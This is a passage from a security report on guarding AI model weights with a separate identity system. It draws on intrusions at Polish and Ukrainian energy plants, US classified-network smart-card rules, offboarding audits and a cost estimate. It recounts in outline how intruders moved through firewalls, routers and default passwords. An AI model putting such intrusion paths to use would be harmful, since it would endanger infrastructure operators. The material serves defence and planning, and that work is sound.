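1. They used the farm's compromised firewall to reach a router that connected to the grid operator by mobile network.
2. They logged in to the router. Its installer had changed the default password, and investigators could not determine how the attackers got past the new one.
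3. Through the router, they entered a private mobile network that the grid operator ran for many sites. It allowed any device to connect to any other.
4. They found a controller at the heat plant that still had its default password, and used it to enter the plant's control network.

After a week of looking around, they shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system. Staff restored both quickly enough that no customer lost heat or electricity.

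The plant's own firewall rejected several login attempts, including some with a username associated with a company that installs remote-control equipment at renewable energy sites. The attackers got in instead through the plant's second outside connection, which ran through a network that somebody else managed. CERT Polska now recommends that plants trust such a network no more than the internet unless they can verify how its operator has secured it.

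The grid operators did have one useful rule, which required all messages between their systems and a farm's controller to travel over a serial link that carries only a narrow set of commands. CERT Polska thinks this makes it harder for an intruder at a farm to break into the operator, and it describes no such break-in. But the rule did not cover the router's administration page, which was accessible over a separate cable connected to the farm's network. Designers of a weight environment could make the same mistake if they tightly restricted the interface through which researchers query a model but left the server's management port on an ordinary network.

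The second plant's case almost went unrecorded. Contractors were doing maintenance that day, so the plant assumed one of the contractors' engineers had made a mistake and reported the shutdown only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks.

When separation works completely, there may be nothing to report except a few rejected logins. Published cases therefore overrepresent failures, and nobody can use them to estimate how often separate domains fail or to show that they usually succeed.

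### Would a separate plant directory have stopped these attacks?

The answers in the table are judgements, since no investigator tested the alternative.

| Attack | Logins the attackers used | Would a separate directory have stopped them? |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian power companies | Valid remote-access accounts, some of which the attackers created | Perhaps, if the accounts came from the office directory |
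| Volt Typhoon at the water utility | Administrator and domain accounts | Only if the shared vCenter server had been separate too |
| Polish wind and solar farms | Accounts on the firewall, then default passwords | No, because the logins did not come from a directory |
| Large Polish heat plant | Accounts on the firewall, then domain accounts | It might have protected the control systems, but not the office |
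| Second Polish heat plant | A router login, then a default password | No |

The two "no" answers show the risk of removing the corporate directory without replacing it. A weight environment contains network switches, storage controllers and management ports, and each may arrive with a default password. If the environment has its own directory, its staff can manage most of these logins in one place. They still need to list the devices that can't use the directory and give each one a different password.

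Suppliers are part of the problem because they often set the first password. *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps* relays advice from US agencies that operators should require installers and suppliers to enforce password changes.

Suppliers may also want a permanent connection for maintenance, which ICS-CERT says plants should not allow. The operator should open the connection for each job, close it after a set time, and hold suppliers to the same rules as employees. An AI company will probably get similar requests from the makers of its processors, storage and cooling equipment. For machines that hold weights, it could refuse remote access altogether and have the supplier's engineer come in person, with an escort.

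Remote access for the company's own staff needs a similar rule. In Ukraine and at the large Polish plant, one successful login at the edge of the network gave the attackers everything they needed. The gateway to the weights should not store a login for the next machine, and that machine should require the researcher's card again.

None of these attacks is known to have depended on a trust between an office directory and a plant directory. Storm-0501 provides better evidence against such trusts, because it crossed from one subsidiary to another through trusts between their domains. Joining plant machines to the office domain is riskier than a trust, because the office's administrators then control those machines outright. Some of Volt Typhoon's victims seem to have done this. Both arrangements save engineers a second login, and both would appear as arrows on a map of control paths.

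## What do classified government networks show?

Classified government networks are a clearer example of separate identity systems than power plants. The US Department of Defense gives staff one smart card for its unclassified networks and another for its Secret network, and the certificates on the two cards come from different root certificate authorities. The rules for both are public, so an outsider can see which parts of the systems are separate and which are shared. Much less is public about whether the separation has ever stopped an intruder.

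### Two cards and two roots

A defence employee signs in to the unclassified network, NIPRNET, with a Common Access Card. To use the Secret network, SIPRNET, she needs a second card. Each card has its own public key infrastructure (PKI), which consists of the CAs, card offices and rules behind its certificates. The Department of Defense's *Public Key Infrastructure and Public Key Enabling* (2023) assigns the main jobs:

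| | Unclassified networks | Secret network |
|---|---|---|
| Root CA | NSA | NSA |
| Issuing CAs | Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) | DISA |
| System for issuing cards | Defense Manpower Data Center, which is part of the department's personnel agency | DISA |
| Approval of the certificate rules | The department's chief information officer | The director of the NSA |

This division follows the policy of the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for the US government's most sensitive computer systems. Its *National Policy for Public Key Infrastructure in National Security Systems* (2009) assigned unclassified systems to the PKI that the rest of the federal government uses and Secret systems to a new one. Top Secret systems have a third PKI, which the intelligence agencies manage.

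The department's scheme does not cover the most closely held military projects, known as special access programmes. The department says these programmes' systems must be managed independently because the material is so sensitive. Model weights are arguably closer to this material than to the ordinary contents of a Secret network.

Administrators carry more cards than other staff. On the unclassified networks, they need a separate card for administration, and those who run the directory need another that they don't use on ordinary servers. This is much like Microsoft's tiers. An administrator who works on both networks could easily carry five cards.

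### Getting a Secret card

CNSS's *Instruction for National Security Systems Public Key Infrastructure X.509 Certificate Policy* (2009) sets out how agencies issue cards for Secret networks. In the October 2014 version, the applicant must appear in person before a registration officer, or before a "trusted agent" who checks her documents on the officer's behalf. She shows either a federal smart card or two identity documents, one of them a government photo ID. The officer or agent then confirms three more things from official records:

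- her citizenship
- a current clearance at Secret level or above
- an existing account on a Secret network

A trusted agent passes the information on securely but can't issue a card, and a registration officer has to approve the request. An AI company with several research sites could copy this by having a trained colleague at each site check passports and a single office issue the cards.

The two systems are linked at this point because a Common Access Card, as a federal smart card, counts as proof of identity for the Secret system. An intruder who obtained a Common Access Card in a false name would still need the clearance and the Secret account. However, CNSS's rules for the registration system don't cover the outside databases that officers consult, because CNSS doesn't count them as part of that system. Someone who could alter those records could make an impostor look eligible, much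 as an intruder in a company's personnel system could.

CNSS also allows one temporary link for devices at the edge of a Secret network. The person responsible for such a device may be unable to access a Secret network until the device is working, so she can request its certificate with her unclassified card over an unclassified network. The registration officer must first confirm that she has a Secret account and a Secret certificate. She must then prove within five days that she holds the key to that Secret certificate, or the CA revokes the device's certificate.

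These edge devices have their own certificate type, so other systems can detect that the exception applied. CNSS grants no waivers, so an agency that wants to do something differently has to get the policy changed or a new certificate type created. A weight environment would benefit from the same rule, since it is easy to grant one researcher an informal exception and then forget about it.

### When a card goes missing

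The holder must report a lost or stolen card immediately. The certificate authority then revokes all the certificates on it, or suspends them while staff investigate. If the loss is confirmed, the holder must repeat the whole registration in person. Nobody may load new keys onto the old card, and if it turns up, staff destroy it.

Suspension is for doubtful cases, such as when an owner has mislaid her card somewhere she believes is secure or has failed to turn up for duty. Her manager or superior officer must vouch for her before the suspension is lifted, and she can't use the suspended key to support the request. She can use a key to request its own revocation, even if someone may have stolen it, because a thief who did the same would only lock himself out.

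Revocation takes time to spread across a network this large. After a key is reported stolen, the issuing CA has six hours to produce a new revocation list and another four to publish it. The central repository then has six hours to collect the list, and each agency must fetch updates at least every six hours. If every step took the maximum time, systems at another agency could accept the stolen key for 22 hours. The lists can also remain valid for up to seven days, so a disconnected system relying on an old list might accept the key for most of a week. A weight environment with its own table of accepted certificates avoids this delay.

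The government is more lenient about lost encryption keys than RAND's SL5, which bans recovering them. CNSS requires a stored copy of each key that decrypts data, so that an employee who loses her card can still read her old encrypted email. She can recover the key with another valid certificate or by proving her identity to a registration officer. Other people can request it if an officer confirms they are authorized. Recovery is less risky here than it would be for model weights, because an employee's old key opens only her own messages.

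### How independent are the two roots?

The separate roots protect against a stolen signing key. A thief who copied the key of an unclassified CA could forge Common Access Cards, but Secret systems would reject them because their certificates don't lead back to the right root.

The organisations that manage the keys are much less separate than the keys themselves. The NSA runs both roots, and DISA runs the issuing CAs for both networks. One programme office coordinates the two PKIs, and DISA also audits the registration officers on both sides. A mistake in DISA's procedures, or a dishonest employee with duties on both sides, could therefore affect both networks. It is unclear from the public rules whether any individual has such duties, and therefore whether an administrator of the unclassified system, acting alone, could get into the Secret one.

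The department's coalition networks, which it shares with allies and other partners, are a better example of independence. The Air Force runs their root, which the department does not count as part of its own PKI. Coalition certificates don't work on NIPRNET or SIPRNET, so an intruder who took over the coalition root could impersonate people on coalition networks but would gain nothing directly on the other two.

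An AI company could probably reproduce the split between NIPRNET and SIPRNET within a few months by having its existing identity team run a second certificate authority. The coalition arrangement is harder to copy because it needs a second team.

CNSS also allows the Secret PKI's root to certify PKIs run by other organisations, after a review and a signed agreement, so that their users can work with US agencies. This has the same effect as adding a trusted issuer to a gateway. An intruder who took over a partner's CA could issue certificates that US systems recognise, but would still need an account that those certificates opened. A weight environment has no allies to admit, so it doesn't need such agreements.

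### Why agencies merged their Secret systems

Agencies' identity systems used to be more separate at the Secret level. In 2009, the Department of Defense and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) each ran its own CAs for Secret systems. CNSS told both to move to a single hierarchy under the NSA's root. Agencies that didn't want to run a CA could get certificates from a shared provider, which is now DISA. The deadline for joining was 1 October 2012, and that month CNSS (2012) issued a directive with further requirements and deadlines for using the new certificates.

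The directive's stated aims were to protect resources while achieving interoperability and "controlled information sharing". An FBI analyst and a military officer who both have Secret clearances may need to read each other's documents, which is difficult if neither agency's systems recognise the other's cards. Under the Department of Defense's current rules, its systems can accept a Secret card from any federal department if the card is strong enough for the system. But this means that if a careless card office at one agency issues a card to someone posing as an employee, that person can now use it to identify themselves to another agency's systems.

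This merger is reasonable evidence that separate identity systems hinder joint work, even in organisations that take secrecy very seriously. It is weaker evidence that separation is expensive, because CNSS gives no costs. The agencies merged their systems only within the Secret level and did not join them to the unclassified system. An AI company that followed their example would put all researchers with access to weights on one identity system, even those on rival teams, and keep that system separate from email.

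The history also gives less reason to read government practice as an endorsement of separate roots. CNSS describes the Secret PKI as a way to close the gap between the unclassified and Top Secret systems, and it never argues in the documents quoted here that two roots are safer than one. The networks were separate anyway, and a card for an isolated network needs CAs and revocation services that the network can reach. The second root may therefore exist as much because the network was isolated as because of any worry about stolen signing keys.

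### Authorised users

Chelsea Manning, Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira, who all leaked classified US documents, were authorised users of classified systems. A separate card would not have kept any of them out, because the government would have issued them one. At most, it could have kept them off systems for which they had no card and made it easier to trace what they did on the systems they could use.

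The registration process could not have caught them either, because the officer checks that an applicant has a clearance and an account, not which documents she needs for her work. A separate control has to limit what she can read and copy after she signs in.

Such limits are easier to set for weights than for documents. An intelligence analyst has to read a report to use it, and can then repeat what it says. A researcher can often work through a limited interface without reading the weights, and nobody can memorise terabytes of numbers. However, RAND points out that a model's architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorise, and that many more people need to know it. A second login or a copy-resistant interface would do little to protect it.

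### Would the same arrangement suit an AI company?

The government can enforce its rules in ways an AI company can't. Every applicant for a Secret card has already passed a background check, so the card office doesn't have to run one, and someone who leaks classified documents risks prison. A company has to do its own vetting. It can sue a thief or report him to the police, but that may achieve little if he is already working for a foreign government.

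The Secret network is also more like a second office than a weight environment is. It has its own email, websites and signed documents, and an analyst may be able to stay on it all day. A well-designed weight environment has no email, so a researcher who wants to read a new paper, ask a colleague a question and then run an experiment has to keep moving in and out of it. The company can reduce this switching by adding tools to the weight environment, but each tool adds software that someone has to patch and an intruder can attack. The company can also make switching easier, but that weakens the separation. Defence agencies face the same problem, but probably less often in a working day.

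SIPRNET also has no equivalent of the copies of a model that serve the public, which are the hardest to isolate.

The company can use a simpler system because it has far fewer users. The Secret PKI covers military staff, contractors, other federal departments and some exchange personnel from allied countries, so it needs a hierarchy of certificate authorities and a chain of repositories to distribute revocation lists. A weight environment with one or two hundred users needs only a card office, a table of certificates and a few people who know everyone on the list.

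The Department of Defense now allows AI systems and other software that act on someone's behalf to have their own certificates, on both the unclassified and Secret networks. An AI company could easily do the same. An agent running experiments overnight would then sign in as itself, not as the researcher who started it. The company could give the agent fewer rights than the researcher, count agents separately when it limits access to weights, and shut one down without locking the researcher out.

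## What does running two identity systems cost?

Most of the cost of a second identity system is people's time. For 100 users, the estimate below is about $5 million a year, nearly two-thirds of it for the staff who run the system. For 2,000 users, it is about $27 million a year, half of it for the time researchers spend logging in. The company also has to do many routine jobs twice, correctly, for years, or the two systems will gradually become less separate.

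| Job | What the second system adds | Does it grow with the number of users? |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | An identity check in person, a card, a spare and a laptop | Yes |
| Changing role | Edits to a second set of permissions | Yes |
| Leaving | Another account to close and more equipment to collect | Yes |
| Access reviews | A second list for managers to confirm | Yes |
| Devices | A second laptop to buy, track and replace | Yes |
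| Help desk | A card office that people visit | Partly |
| Monitoring | Another set of logs to match with the first | Partly |
| Patching | Updates for another identity provider and its tools | Hardly |
| On-call staff | Someone who can reach the machines at night | Hardly |
| Audits | Another outside test and another map of control paths | Hardly |

### One researcher's departure

Suppose a researcher resigns, and her last day is a Friday. The personnel office enters the date, and the corporate identity provider closes her account at five o'clock. She can no longer log in to her email, chat or code repository.

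The weight environment gets no such signal, so her manager has to tell the card office. Its staff then have several things to do:

- remove her certificate from the table and end any open session
- collect her card and laptop, and destroy the spare card in the safe
- close or reassign any application accounts she set up, such as one that runs evaluations overnight
- replace her if she approved requests or held a share of a key

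But the manager is on holiday, and his deputy doesn't know about the card office. On Monday everyone can see that her corporate account is closed, so they assume the job is done. If the gateway requires both logins, she still can't get in. If it relies on the second login alone, her card works until somebody reviews the list, which could be three months later if reviews are quarterly. The evaluation account may last longer, because it doesn't have her name on it.

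The US tax agency, the IRS, had a similar problem. *Assessment of Processes to Grant Access to Sensitive Systems* (2024), by the agency's inspector general (TIGTA), identified 279 people who still had access to at least one sensitive system even though the IRS had recorded them as departed. The IRS had removed all of them from its network, which it said reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. The number is small compared with the 91,661 authorised users, but it would be fairer to compare it with the number of people who had left.

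TIGTA also couldn't match 88 of the 364 sensitive systems to the IRS's access records at first, because the two lists used different names. A company with two directories could have the same trouble matching a person's accounts, so both directories should record the same employee number for each person.

At the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), nobody was responsible for the whole process when an employee left. FTC OIG's *Audit of the FTC's Controls Over the Offboarding Process* (2025) examined 20 departures and found at least one unfinished task in every case. Six accounts with outside legal databases stayed open too long, from 8 to 59 days after the employee left. Staff also recorded nine identity cards as returned before receiving them. The auditors chose the 20 cases by judgement, not at random, and found no security incidents.

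Other organisations also often close accounts late. HSToday reports that at FEMA, the US disaster agency, 75 percent of the leavers' accounts that auditors examined stayed active past the last workday. MeriTalk reports a figure of 84 percent at Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which includes people who had changed position. Horton (2026) reports a survey in which 77 percent of UK organisations failed to close leavers' logins immediately. SailPoint, which ran the survey, sells identity software and so benefits from an alarming result.

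In a survey of 500 IT and security decision makers for FIDO Alliance's *The State of Physical and Digital Identity in the Enterprise*, most thought their organisation could revoke all of a leaver's access within 24 hours, but more than a third reported failures. This suggests that a company shouldn't trust its own impression of how quickly it revokes access. The figures don't show how long a leaver's account typically stays open, because an account left open for one extra evening counts as a failure. They also don't compare companies with one identity system to companies with two.

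Former employees can do serious damage if they keep their access for even a few hours. In February 2025, a software company dismissed twin brothers during an online meeting. They immediately began attacking its systems and deleted about 96 US government databases over several hours, according to the Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*. Outsiders can also exploit leftover accounts. CISA's *Threat Actor Leverages Compromised Account of Former Employee* describes such a case at a US state government organisation.

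The number of accounts left active after employees leave depends heavily on the number of users. The FTC lost 134 of its 1,292 full-time employees in a year, or about 10 percent. Suppose an AI company has the same turnover, misses 5 percent of departures, and takes 45 days on average to notice each one it missed. With 100 users, a former employee's account would be active about 6 percent of the time. With 2,000 users, an average of 1.3 such accounts would be active at any moment.

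### How the two systems grow back together

Two identity systems can start out fully separate and become connected over time. A contractor needs access for two weeks, so an administrator lets the gateway accept his corporate login. A colleague copies a corporate group into the new directory to save typing. Somebody builds a dashboard that has an application account in both systems. Each of these shortcuts saves an afternoon's work, and nobody has a reason to remove it later.

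Even careful administrators feel pressure to manage separate systems from one place. *ESAE Admin forest* (Zivkovic, 2021), a Microsoft forum post from February 2021, describes running several completely isolated forests. Microsoft had recently retired the red forest, partly because of its complexity. Zivkovic wrote that managing remote desktops, software deployment and other tools separately in each forest was "becoming very tedious", and he wanted one new forest from which to manage them all.

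The request is sensible for an overworked administrator, and one well-protected management forest might be safer than several neglected sets of tools. But an intruder who took over the new forest could then reach every forest that had been isolated. One forum post isn't evidence of how often administrators reconnect systems this way, but it shows that the request can come from someone who understands the security design and wants to improve it.

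Microsoft's clean-up gives some idea of how many unused tenants and applications an organisation can accumulate. Under its Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme, Microsoft had removed 5.75 million inactive tenants and 730,000 unused applications by September 2024, according to its *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024). By April 2025 it had removed another 550,000 tenants. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) puts the number of unused applications removed at 1.4 million.

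An AI company won't have millions of tenants. Microsoft sells the service that creates them, and it is too large for its numbers to be a good guide for other companies. Its effort is a more useful comparison. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) describes the equivalent of 35,000 engineers working full time on security. In July 2026, Microsoft's measure of how well it keeps credentials from working across boundaries stood at 98.7 percent, so some gaps remained. A single gap can be enough for an intrusion, as Midnight Blizzard showed with one forgotten test application.

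Permissions also drift within a single system. FedScoop reports that auditors found a highly privileged service account at US Customs and Border Protection that all of the more than 76,000 network users could use to change other people's passwords. If an environment holding model weights had an account like that, separate directories would not stop a dishonest researcher from using it.

### An estimate for 100 and 2,000 users

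The first column of figures uses RAND's SL3 cap of 100 people who may run code on the weights. The second is for a company that puts 2,000 people on the system. Apart from RAND's cap, every input is an assumption, since no AI company has published its costs.

| Assumption | 100 users | 2,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| A second laptop each, at $3,000 every three years | $100,000 | $2.0 million |
| Two cards each, at $50 apiece every five years | $2,000 | $40,000 |
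| 8 or 24 staff, at $400,000 a year each | $3.2 million | $9.6 million |
| Servers, software and outside security tests | $1.0 million | $2.0 million |
| 6 minutes of extra logins a day, for 230 days, at $300 an hour | $690,000 | $13.8 million |
| **Total per year** | **$5.0 million** | **$27.4 million** |
| Total per user | $50,000 | $14,000 |

The eight staff might be four identity engineers, two card officers and two people who look after the management tools and logs. The number of staff and the minutes lost per day affect the total most:

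| Change to the estimate | 100 users | 2,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| Half the staff | $3.4 million | $22.6 million |
| Twice the staff | $8.2 million | $37.0 million |
| 2 minutes a day | $4.5 million | $18.2 million |
| 30 minutes a day | $7.8 million | $82.6 million |

Thirty minutes is plausible for a researcher who keeps leaving the weight environment to read a paper or answer a message. A company with 2,000 users should therefore focus on making logins quicker and less frequent. For a company with 100 users, the obvious way to save money is to cut staff, but this is risky because a team of four may fall behind on patches, and a gateway that relies only on a badly run second system can be less safe than plain federation.

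Instead of giving each researcher a second laptop, an AI company could use locked-down virtual desktops, which run on a server and appear on the user's screen. Microsoft has moved some higher-risk users to these. Skipping the second laptop would save only 2 percent of the total cost for 100 users, and an intruder on a researcher's ordinary laptop could then watch and control her session.

In the earlier worked example, which uses invented numbers, requiring both logins cut the yearly chance of losing the weights from 5 percent to 1.1 percent. With those numbers, the system for 100 users would pay for itself if a theft would cost the company more than about $130 million. For 2,000 users, the threshold is about $700 million. Drift raises both thresholds. If it introduced five shared management tools and the risk rose to 3.4 percent, the threshold for 100 users would be about $310 million.

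The cost of a theft is hard to estimate. The company would still have its own copy of the model, so it might lose less than it spent on training. The harm to other people could be far larger, but the calculation doesn't include it.

### Access that ends by itself

Keeping the number of users small reduces nearly every cost in the estimate. After a large leak of tax data, the IRS removed almost everyone's access to one sensitive data warehouse and required people to justify getting it back and obtain an executive's approval. The number of users fell by about 25 percent, according to the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). Presumably many of the people who didn't regain access no longer needed it.

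The IRS also made people renew their approval regularly. A weight environment could have every certificate in its table expire after 30 days unless the research team's leader renews it. If the card office missed a departure, the leaver's access would last 15 days on average instead of 45. For 100 users, that means 1,200 renewals a year, or 20 hours of work at a minute each. A busy leader might renew the whole list without reading it. Showing her when each person last used the weights would help, because she could drop anyone who hadn't signed in that month.

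### A feed that can only disable accounts

Waiting for a certificate to expire is too slow when the company has just dismissed someone. Instead, the corporate personnel system can send that person's employee number to the weight environment. A small program inside the environment looks up the number in its own table, marks the person's certificate inactive and ends her sessions. The program can do nothing else, so an intruder in the personnel system can't use it to let himself in. The message should contain only a fixed-length number, because a program that reads complicated input is more likely to have a flaw that an attacker can exploit.

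Long leave should also trigger the feed. TIGTA found that in June 2025, about 17,000 of nearly 21,500 IRS employees on administrative leave still had network access, and more than 14,000 could still use at least one sensitive system. They had accepted an offer to resign but were still employees, so a feed triggered only by the end of employment would have missed them.

The feed can also fail without anyone noticing. MeriTalk reports that the IRS left 23 of 52 departing employees enrolled in a programme for using personal devices, and removed them the day after auditors pointed this out. The personnel system should send a message every day, even when nobody has left, so that the card office can investigate if one doesn't arrive. An intruder could still hold back one leaver's number and send the rest, so the 30-day expiry remains necessary.

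An intruder who controls the personnel system could use its feed to lock everyone out, sending all 100 employee numbers in a few seconds. If two card officers had to see each person together for ten minutes, reinstating everyone would take about two working days. During that time, managers would press for a quicker way in, which may be what the intruder wanted.

A daily limit prevents most of this. With about ten departures a year, the program could act on the first two messages each day and hold the rest until a card officer has phoned the departing employees' managers. Large layoffs would need extra manual work. The intruder could still disable two people's accounts a day, and would probably choose those of the card officers or the engineer on call. The feed should therefore not be able to disable those accounts, and the managers of the people who hold them should close them in person.

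If the gateway requires both logins, an intruder who controls the corporate identity provider can lock out the researchers even without the feed. The feed then adds little new risk, and it still removes accounts that might become dangerous if someone later dropped the corporate login requirement.

### Testing for new connections

Even if the company disables leavers' accounts, new control paths can still open between the two systems. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each month that somebody opens one. If nobody checks, the chance that at least one path is open after three years is 52 percent. If the company checks every month and closes whatever it finds, the chance that one is open at any given time stays at or below 2 percent. This assumes that the check finds every path, which it won't, but even an imperfect monthly check is much better than one every three years. Based on its own programme,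 Microsoft similarly recommends continuous checks over periodic audits.

Some of these checks are simple. A tester can try to enter the weight environment with a corporate administrator's login. The company can also add a fictitious employee to both systems, record his resignation, and measure how long his card keeps working. Mapping the control paths takes more work, but software can compare each month's map with the last one and show only the new paths.

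### What has to stay outside

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), explains why it is difficult for a company to put all its secrets in the weight environment. Some of those secrets are algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. Unlike weights, which are files that a company can keep in one place, insights "resist centralization" because they are spread across code on developers' drives, documents, chat messages and people's memories.

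Algorithmic insights are very valuable. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power that language models needed to reach a given level of performance. But a thief may be able to learn such an insight from a conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

To bring the insights into the weight environment, the company would have to move its researchers' chat, documents and code there too. The environment could then grow from 100 users to 2,000 and would become another office network, with all the software and exceptions that made the first one hard to defend. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues instead recommend compartmentalization, which means dividing information, staff and systems so that few people know the whole of anything important. They expect strictly protecting insights to disrupt daily work more than strictly protecting weights does.

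They also accept that a company may protect weights and insights to different levels, for example weights at the fourth of RAND's five security levels and insights at the second. Such a company should keep the weights, their decryption keys and the code that controls access to them behind the separate identity system, and still pay to harden the corporate login for everything else.
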